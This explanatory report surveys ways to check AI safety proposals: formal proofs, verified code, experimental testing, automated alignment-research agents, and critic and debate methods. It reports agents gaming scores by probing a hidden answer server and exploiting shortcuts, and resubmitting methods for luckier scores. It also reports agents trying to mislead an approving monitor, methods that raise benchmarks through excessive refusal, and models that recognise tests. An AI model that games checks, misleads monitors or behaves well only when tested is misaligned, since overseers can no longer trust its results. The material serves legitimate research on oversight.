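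Bastounis and colleagues also give a much simpler example. They asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong, because at *x* = 0 it equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true, but the proof it was asked to translate was still wrong. An AI that only has to produce code the kernel accepts has an incentive to repair or replace a bad argument without mentioning it.

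This matters only if a developer relies on something in the written proof beyond the theorem, such as an explanation of why a safety method works or an intermediate result that isn't in the Lean file.

OpenAI's later work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, shows how people and a proof checker can divide the work. The company announced a proof that the theory has sound mathematical foundations, which is half of another million-dollar problem. Five outside physicists examined whether the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied that it did. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

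On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a version of the Navier–Stokes result with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists certified the Riemann proof. A later article, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, says nobody outside the two teams had reported confirming that either Lean file states the real problem. Both reports could be right if the specialists only checked that the proof ran. The new Navier–Stokes proof also depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released.

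### Verified code

Programmers can use the same approach to check software. They write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a tool checks a proof that the program meets it. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not only those that somebody has tested.

Proof checking can work very well. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang and colleagues, 2011) used random programs to look for errors in compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions for a machine. It found hundreds of bugs in ordinary compilers. It also tested CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness, and in about six years of computing time found no case where the verified part produced wrong code.

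The proof rules out errors only in what it covers, though. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, caused by false assumptions that the verified parts relied on. Many were at the boundary between verified and unverified code. For example, a proof may assume that the operating system delivers each message intact, and the system fails when it doesn't.

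AI systems have made verified code easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44% in Verus, a tool for the Rust language, and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the success rates don't show how much easier one language is than another. On an older set of Dafny problems, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. These results predate the current models, which presumably do better.

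Writing the specification is a separate problem. Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

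Most programmers would spot this omission, but specifications for larger programs are harder to get right. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2025) tested models on writing code, specifications and proofs. Even the best model wrote a correct and complete specification for only about half of the tasks. Newer models probably write better specifications, but a rising success rate for proofs doesn't show this. A proof checker shows the AI when a proof fails, whereas an incomplete specification can pass every automatic check.

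### Proofs about AI systems in the world

A more ambitious idea is to prove that an AI system will behave safely in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

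Suppose an AI controls the heater in a hospital incubator, where the temperature must never exceed 38°C. In the world model, the heater raises the temperature by at most 1°C a minute, and the temperature never rises while the heater is off. A small program forces the heater off whenever the temperature is 36°C or higher.

If the incubator starts at or below 37°C, it will never get hotter than that. When the temperature is below 36°C, the heater can add at most 1°C in the next minute, which keeps it below 37°C. At 36°C or above, the heater is off and the temperature can't rise. The same reasoning applies to each later minute. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI makes its decisions, because the small program overrides them.

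Now suppose sunlight falls on the incubator. The temperature may rise past 38°C with the heater off, even though the proof is still valid. Engineers could correct the world model by including some heating from sunlight. The proof would then fail, showing that the incubator needs a cooling fan or a blind. The verifier is useful because it shows what follows from the assumptions, but somebody has to realize that the assumptions should include sunlight.

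#### What ARIA has done

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which David Dalrymple originally led. ARIA planned to pay a team to develop the machine-learning systems that the approach needs, but in late 2025 it cancelled the second phase of this work shortly before applications closed. In an interview, ARIA (2025) explained that a dedicated team had become less valuable because the agency now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same capabilities soon.

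The programme put more effort into the tools people need for this kind of work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes plans to turn them into open infrastructure and apply them first in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Nora Ammann has since taken over as programme director and written a new version of its thesis.

This looks like a bet that proofs will become plentiful while good ways of stating what to prove remain scarce. The choice of first applications also makes sense, because engineers design computer chips and software to follow exact rules and so already have much of the world model. They have no comparable model of a chatbot's effect on its users.

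#### Proofs about small neural networks

Researchers can also try to prove things about a neural network directly. Take a tiny network with one input, *x*, between 0 and 1, and the output

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 0.5).

Each "max" is an artificial neuron that outputs zero if its input is negative. A quick way to find an upper limit on *y* is to consider each neuron separately. The first is never more than 1 and the second is never less than 0, so *y* is at most 1. This limit is correct but imprecise, because the neurons can't take those values at the same time.

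An exact proof considers two cases. If *x* is at most 0.5, the second neuron is zero and *y* equals *x*. If *x* is greater than 0.5, *y* equals *x* − (*x* − 0.5), which is 0.5. So *y* is never more than 0.5. But each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

Good methods avoid examining most of the cases. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that the network would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. The researchers could define this property exactly, since the inputs were distances, angles and speeds.

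Language models are vastly larger, and nobody can state their important properties so precisely. Gross and colleagues took a small step toward proofs about them in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They proved minimum accuracies for small transformers, the type of network behind language models. These transformers were trained to find the largest of a few numbers. Understanding how a network worked let the researchers write shorter proofs, but even for this simple task, the shorter proofs generally guaranteed less. Small unexplained errors inside the network also added up, which made it harder to write short proofs with strong guarantees.

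### Objections to formal guarantees

Critics doubt that anyone can build an accurate enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that people lack the detailed models and measurements needed to extend strong guarantees to the physical world. A proof that a laboratory machine will never make a dangerous virus, for example, would need a way to calculate which genetic sequences are dangerous.

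Dalrymple and colleagues agree that the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and they allow the model to include uncertainty. A model can be useful without being complete, as long as it errs in the safe direction. For the incubator, engineers don't need to predict the sunlight at noon next Tuesday if they have a reliable upper limit on it. This reply is convincing where people know such limits, but it is much weaker for an AI that talks to millions of people, because nobody knows an upper limit on what a conversation can lead somebody to do.

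Harm is similarly difficult to define. A temperature above 38°C is easy to specify, but "harm to a user" could include bad medical advice or a damaged friendship. Supporters can reply that a specification doesn't have to cover everything people care about. A proof that an AI cannot send data outside a building is valuable even if it doesn't show that the AI gives good advice. But a developer can't show that a general-purpose assistant is safe by proving only the properties that are easy to define.

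The broadest objection, which came up in the 2022 exchange under Leike's proposal, is that every formal proof rests on informal judgement. The faulty definition of `moved` is a small example, since the kernel had no way to detect that decreases mattered.

Formalisation still reduces the amount that people must judge. Someone reviewing the `moved` proof has to judge only one definition and one statement, however long the proof is. The five physicists had a much larger job, but they could approve the Yang–Mills result without fully understanding the more than a thousand pages of mathematics behind it.

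How much work a proof checker saves depends on the definitions. Mathematicians have used prime numbers for more than two thousand years, so a mistake in a formal definition of them would soon produce results that mathematicians know are wrong. Nobody has a formal definition of deception that has been tested as thoroughly. Judging a fifty-page definition from a proposer might be as hard as judging the original argument.

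Reviewers can make these judgements more reliable by writing the formal statement before they see the proposer's version. Two teams can also formalise the same claim separately, then ask an AI to prove in Lean that their statements are equivalent. If it finds a counterexample, at least one team has made a mistake. If it finds a proof, a careless slip is unlikely, but both teams may still share a wrong idea of what deception is.

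### The lemma and the code in the six-claim example

The lemma in the earlier example suits a proof checker. If *w*ᵢ stands for the model's weights after *i* training steps and double bars mean distance, the formal statement is that ‖*w*₁₀₀₀ − *w*₀‖ ≤ 10 whenever ‖*w*ᵢ₊₁ − *w*ᵢ‖ ≤ 0.01 at every step. The proof uses the fact that a direct route is never longer than one with stops. An AI could write the proof in Lean within minutes, and a reviewer who ran `comparator` wouldn't need to read it.

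The reviewer should spend the time checking what "distance" means. The lemma uses ordinary straight-line distance, which combines the changes in all the weights. Suppose the training code instead limits the change in each weight to 0.01 per step. In a model with a billion weights, a single step could then be as long as 0.01 × √1,000,000,000, or about 316. After 1,000 steps, the model could be about 316,000 from where it started, not 10. The lemma would still be true, but its assumption would not hold for this training run.

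The claim that the code implements the method is only partly suitable for proof. The short program suggested earlier, which limits each training step, can be specified exactly. It must return an update with a length of at most 0.01. This requirement alone isn't enough, because a program that always returned zero would meet it and the model would never learn. The specification should also require that an update already within the limit is returned unchanged, and that a longer one is shortened to the limit without changing direction.

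A proof can then show that the program does this for every possible update. The specification also has to allow for rounding, because computers store weights with limited precision and a step could slightly exceed the limit. Engineers still need to confirm that no other part of the training software changes the weights. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in verified systems at this kind of boundary between verified code and the software around it.

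Other parts of the method have no exact specification. The code is supposed to penalise lies, but nobody can prove that it does without a formal definition of a lie. The reviewer can prove that the program subtracts a penalty whenever the grader labels an answer a lie, but people have to check by experiment whether the grader's labels are correct.

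## Testing a proposal by experiment

A proof checker can confirm the lemma in the six-claim example, but no proof can show that the training makes a model less deceptive. Someone has to train a model and count how often it deceives people before and after. If the training doesn't work, the count won't fall, however convincing the argument for it was.

It matters who tests a proposal, even if everyone is honest. Suppose a proposer tries 150 training methods that all have no effect, and scores each on a benchmark where chance alone typically shifts the result by 2 points. The best of the 150 will score about 5 points higher than the untrained model. The proposer can report this improvement in good faith, but it will disappear when a reviewer tests the winning method on new questions.

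A held-out test guards against choosing a method that scored well by luck. It uses questions that the proposer has never seen and that nobody has used to choose between methods. The second condition is easy to break by accident. If a reviewer tries the ten leading methods on the held-out questions and picks the best, the choice again favors lucky methods, and the reviewer needs fresh questions to judge the winner.

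Reviewers can also replicate a result by repeating the work to see if they get the same answer. Scoring the same trained model again can reveal a scoring error. Training a new model with the same code but different random numbers can reveal that the first run was lucky. A team that writes its own code from the description may find that the improvement came from something the description left out. Trying the method on a larger model shows whether it depended on a quirk of the original, smaller one.

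### A score that agents learned to game

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's answers, many of which are wrong. The aim is for the strong model to do much better than the weaker one. The problem is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are.

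The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The "best possible score" is the score the strong model gets when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that gets 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a task about people's preferences between chatbot replies. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

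The researchers kept the correct answers on a separate server. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, but got back only a score. Agents could still work out an answer by changing their prediction on one two-choice question, submitting again and seeing whether the score went up. They did this on the questions they were least sure of. They also trained many copies of a model with different random numbers and kept whichever scored best.

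Agents also found shortcuts on two other test tasks, in mathematics and coding. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On the coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program instead. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and after they blocked them, the agents found new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries.

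A common safeguard is to include test questions from a different source than the training questions. This did not catch the shortcuts in maths and coding, because the shortcuts worked on the new questions too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying an agent's ideas on entirely new datasets. They applied the two ideas they had selected from the chat task to maths and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not the methods. The better idea recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding. The other recovered 0.75 in maths but made coding worse.

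Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's shorter account calls this idea the agents' "most effective method", but according to the technical report it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, not 0.97. The method relied on the strong model already having a fairly clear preference between replies, and in the production data those preferences were too weak to help. The researchers suspect they could have drawn the preferences out better. A single trial can't show that the agents' ideas fail at scale, but it does show that a large improvement on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

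### Stricter tests on ten alignment failures

Anthropic's second study, from August 2026, used tests that were much harder to game. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten faults to fix, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel, proposing training methods and trying them on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

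This time an agent had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so it couldn't discover the answers by changing one prediction at a time. Before training, it wrote a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't edit the paper once the results came in. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. The operating system prevented the agents from reading the held-out questions.

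Chen and colleagues measured a method's progress on each benchmark as the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. Raising a score from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 75%, 75% and 0% of the gaps, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting a difficult benchmark.

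| Test | Result of the agents' leading methods |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks the agents were trying to improve | Closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault |
| A held-out benchmark for each fault | Better than the untrained model on all ten |
| Petri, an audit in which an AI invents new scenarios | Better on almost every fault and length of conversation |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Still better than the untrained model |

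The Petri audits are the most independent of these tests of the small models because the researchers chose nothing on the basis of the results. They had used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading methods to audit. However, Claude models proposed the methods and checked the code, and a Claude model also invented the audit scenarios and graded the conversations. If these models share a blind spot, such as one about deception, every stage could miss the same problem. Anthropic has published the code, so other teams can repeat the work with other graders.

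Claude Opus 4.8 also checked the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed it in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The true number may be higher, because the monitor could miss cheating that an agent never wrote about.

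#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average.

Each researcher proposed a method without seeing any results, while the agents had about 150 scored attempts per fault and could learn from each one. Picking the best of so many attempts also overstates the agents' performance, as in the example of 150 useless methods. So the paper doesn't present this as a direct comparison between researchers and agents.

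Anthropic's presentation of the figures for deception may make the agents' advantage over human researchers look larger than it is. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. The agents' average includes only the best method from each run, while the researchers' average includes all their proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and the two shared a central idea, training the model to give the same honest answers under pressure that it gave without it. The comparison is good evidence that agents can try and refine many ideas with few resources, but we can learn little from it about whether their first ideas are better.

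#### A trial on an early Claude

The main experiments used small models, so Chen and colleagues also ran a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial safety training but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual process. In about 60 hours, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

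That is a striking result for so little data, but the agent was trying to raise the audit score itself, so the trial had less protection against lucky or narrow improvements than the main experiments. It covered only ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly less capable than the model it was fixing, scoring 156 against 158 on a general index of AI capability.

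The study first appeared under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that researchers already know how to measure. The first version also said "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The current version says benchmarks chosen in advance decided this, which is more accurate because fallible humans chose the benchmarks.

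### Research questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide what would count as good evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers by human researchers and gave each to an agent running on that model. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a certain kind of prediction model is receiving data that no longer resembles what it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the model and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a major conference.

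The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results. But the agents chose poorly what to test and drew poor conclusions. They dropped promising ideas after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and they kept pursuing weak ideas. When a few possible warning signals failed in the second project, the agent wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

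A small experiment can easily make a good method look useless. Suppose a training method really cuts deceptive answers from 20% to 15%. With 50 test conversations before training and 50 after, the improvement would be statistically significant by the usual standard only about one time in ten. With 1,000 each time, it would be significant about five times in six. A reviewer who reads that a safety problem "did not appear" or that an alternative "did not help" should therefore ask whether the experiment was large enough to detect the problem or the improvement.

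Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail at such work. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders disclosed that they were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but developers have since released stronger models. Still, Opus 4.8 produced useful methods when Anthropic gave it a carefully designed score to improve, and poor research when it had to design the tests itself. Reviewers therefore have good reason to set the tests themselves, or at least to examine the proposer's choice of tests as closely as the results.

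### Better scores without better behaviour

Chen and colleagues showed that a proxy measure can improve greatly while the behaviour it stands for barely changes. They gave agents only one benchmark to work on, instead of several, for prompt injection, a fault in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other.

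The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three benchmarks and a larger team of agents for each. Every team improved results on its own benchmark, but the average change on the other two was close to zero. A reviewer who had seen only the proposer's chosen benchmark would have approved a method that barely reduced the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks.

Many of the highest-scoring methods worked by making the model refuse more. A model that refuses every request does very well on a test of harmful requests. One rejected method left a model answering just 6% of harmless requests. In a separate week-long run, agents tried to fix ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest-scoring method got 48 out of 100 but refused too many harmless requests, while the best method that passed every check got 22. The researchers had expected this and set a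 limit on unnecessary refusals in advance.

Using several benchmarks reduces these problems but does not remove them. For two faults, Chen and colleagues ran Petri audits on each of several methods from different places in the benchmark rankings. The audits score behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst).

| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Audit score for deception | Audit score for prompt injection |
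|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Models trained with the middle-ranked methods behaved much more safely in the audits than those trained with the bottom-ranked ones, so the benchmarks were measuring something real. Models trained with the top-ranked methods behaved about as safely as those in the middle. For deception, the method near the bottom slightly improved the benchmark scores, but the model trained with it behaved worse in the audit than the untrained model. The exact pattern is uncertain because there were only four methods for each fault. Even so, a proposer that reports a small gain, or a further gain on an already high score, should have to show that the gain also appears in some other kind of test.

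### Situations nobody tested

Even an accurate test covers only the situations in it. If 1,000 test conversations contain no deception, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 conversations without deceiving anyone. At that rate, a chatbot that has a million conversations a day would deceive people in about 3,000 of them. The calculation also assumes the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. If people use the chatbot in ways the test left out, it could behave much worse in those conversations.

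Chip designers have long faced a similar problem, since a processor can encounter far more combinations of conditions than anyone could test. Their standard answer is coverage-driven verification. Engineers list the ways situations can differ, and a program generates test cases across that range and checks the chip's behaviour in each. The program also records which parts of the range the tests have reached, so the engineers can see what they haven't yet tested. The Foretellix CTO Blog, whose author helped invent the method, proposes using it for alignment.

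Suppose reviewers testing a chatbot for deception vary five things: who is asking (4 types of user), the topic (10), what the chatbot could gain by lying (6), the length of the conversation (3) and whether it can use other software (2). These make 4 × 10 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 combinations. A thousand conversations chosen at random would cover only about half of them, but would almost certainly include every pair of features, such as every topic with every reason to lie. The reviewers could then test the most worrying of the missing combinations.

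The record can't show a feature that nobody listed. The blog describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from leaving a street crossing. Its designers had never written down that a robot can be dangerous while doing nothing. In the author's experience, omissions like this cause more deaths and failed projects than ordinary programming errors. Tests could cover all 1,440 combinations and still miss deception that occurs only when the chatbot talks to another AI.

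Reviewers also have to decide why further testing has stopped finding new faults. The remaining risk may be small, or the tests may keep missing the same kind of fault. The blog adds that a very capable AI system may be adapting its behaviour to the tests. The blog suggests restoring earlier saved versions of the system and trying new scenarios on them. If these reveal faults in the earlier versions that the original tests missed, the original tests were too narrow.

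### The benchmark and test-recognition claims

The third claim in the six-claim example is that training cuts deceptive answers from 20% to 5% on 1,000 conversations, without loss of capability. When the reviewer's team repeats the test, it should use new conversations from several sources. It should also include harmless requests, to check whether the model gives fewer deceptive answers only because it refuses to answer more often.

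The team should repeat the training as well as the test. Suppose it trains three new models with the proposer's code and finds that they deceive people in 4%, 6% and 14% of conversations. Chance differences between sets of 1,000 conversations are far too small to explain that spread, so the training itself must be unreliable. The proposer's 5% was accurate for the model it tested, but a developer who used the method could easily end up with a model as deceptive as the third.

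Testing a claim of "without loss of capability" takes more questions than people might expect. In Anthropic's August study, the selected methods lowered instruction-following scores on all ten faults, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. All ten methods still passed the capability check. Each instruction-following test had 200 questions, and a score of 70% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The study rejected a method only if the margins before and after training didn't overlap, so it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. To catch a 3-point drop with the same rule, a reviewer would need about 3,600 questions.

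The fourth claim is that the model has become less deceptive and has not just learned to recognise the test. Disguised tests reveal more if reviewers also write an obvious version of each conversation and compare the two. These invented figures show what they might find:

| Model | Deceptive answers in obvious tests | Deceptive answers in disguised tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
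| After training, if it is more honest | 5% | 6% |
| After training, if it recognises obvious tests | 5% | 18% |

The Foretellix blog's suggestion about saved versions is also useful here. If the two columns match early in training but diverge as training continues, the method is probably teaching the model to behave well only when it detects a test. The developer can then reject or change the method.

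A large difference is strong evidence against the claim, but a small one is weaker evidence for it, because the model may recognise both versions. In the runs that tackled ten faults at once, Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made a model more likely to show signs of knowing it was being tested. The clearest sign was a model saying so and explaining how it knew. This check would not catch a model that recognised the test but gave no sign of it.

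## AI critics, debate and arguments trained to be checkable

A disguised test removes only the clues that somebody has thought of, but reviewers who run out of ideas can ask another AI system to suggest other clues. Researchers call methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone scalable oversight. The helper may search a proposal for flaws or argue against the proposer in front of a judge. Developers can also train the proposer to write arguments that are easier to check.

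### Critics that search for flaws

A critic is a model that reads a piece of work and lists the problems it finds, linking each one to a particular passage. A person then checks the list and keeps the real problems, which is usually much quicker than finding them without the critic.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, the programmers confirmed that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and training made CriticGPT more likely to write the kind they ranked highly.

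CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the experienced programmers OpenAI paid to review code, even though the programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. Of the answers in which the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique thought 24% deserved a much lower rating. Without a critique, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its critiques may have persuaded some raters of problems that weren't there. Still, the critic probably found many real errors that people had missed.

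CriticGPT also invented errors. A longer list of problems is more likely to include any particular bug, but also more likely to include false ones. Suppose a safety proposal has ten real flaws. A cautious critic lists five problems, of which four are real, while a thorough one lists 30, of which eight are real. If each problem takes 15 minutes to check, the cautious list takes 75 minutes and the thorough one takes seven and a half hours. With the thorough list, the reviewer spends more than six extra hours to find four more flaws. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between catching more bugs and inventing fewer, but they did not know which balance was best. Programmers who edited the critic's lists caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

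Critics may also invent errors because training rewards it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge improved a model's mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic raised false objections that the judge accepted. A critic rewarded for convincing a judge has the same incentive as a proposer rewarded for approval. CriticGPT's training carried less of this risk because the people ranking its critiques knew where the inserted bugs were.

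McAleese and colleagues got their 2024 results from short pieces of code and did not study bugs spread across many lines. The worst flaws in a safety proposal may well be spread out in the same way. For example, a definition of deception on page 2 may look reasonable until the reader reaches a conclusion on page 30 that depends on it.

### Debate over one disputed step

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides who wins. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Training rewards the winner, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The debaters can also narrow their disagreement until the judge has only a small question to settle.

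Suppose a proposer reports that a model deceived people in 51 of 1,024 test conversations, and its opponent says the true number is 80. Each debater gives a count for the first 512 conversations and another for the last 512. Their totals differ, so they must disagree about at least one half. They divide that half in two and count again. After ten divisions, they disagree about a single conversation, which the judge reads. If the proposer's total is wrong, the proposer has miscounted at least one conversation, and an honest opponent can always lead the debate to one.

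*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step and cites the documentation for a library of ready-made code that the function uses. The second replies that the company's computers run a different version of the library. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

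#### How far debate extends a judge's reach

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and used complexity theory to estimate how much it could help. A judge who can only check a finished answer can handle the problems in NP, but if two perfect debaters argue in front of that judge, the judge can handle every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

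Debate can let a judge check claims whose written proofs would be too long to read. Suppose a debater claims that the first player can always win a board game in which each side makes 100 moves and has two choices each time. A written proof might have to cover all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of opposing moves, or about 10³⁰. In a debate, the two sides play the game. If the claim is true, a perfect debater playing first will win against any opponent, and the judge only has to watch one game and check that both sides followed the rules.

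The judge may not need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which one side writes out every step of a calculation and the other names one step it says is wrong. Suppose the calculation has about a million steps, each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one. The judge needs to read only 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the disputed step, and the other three are its result and its two inputs.

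These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who always settles the final small question correctly. Neither assumption holds for real debaters and judges.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate with limited debaters has a serious weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in debates between people, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this, according to *Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's recording of their post.

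For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these ten claims must be false. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, but the test doesn't give the factors, and finding them is practically impossible. The honest debater therefore knows that the argument is wrong but can't tell which range to challenge.

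In this case the judge could run the fast test too. Safety arguments rarely come with such a test, so the judge may see one debater with a tidy ten-part argument and another who insists that something is wrong but can't say what. The judge can't simply side with the second debater, because anyone can make that complaint about any long argument, even a correct one.

#### Writing out the whole argument

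*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) introduced a form of debate that avoids the problem. An honest debater can win with little more effort than doing the task alone would take, and the number of questions people must answer stays the same however long the work is. For a legal contract, a person might read the same small number of sentences whether the contract was ten pages long or a thousand. The results also cover human judges whose answers are partly random, and the team proved the main theorem for that case in Lean.

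The drawback is that debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that people could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that for a large program, this would mean documentation that already answers every plausible criticism of every part. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that such an argument can be too long for an AI to produce even when the AI's own version is short. Related theoretical work, including *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), looks for similar guarantees with one AI system and no opponent.

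#### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two debate that claim in the same way, and continue until a claim is small enough for a person to judge. The prover gets a larger reward when the estimator's probabilities are further off, but only if it correctly said in which direction.

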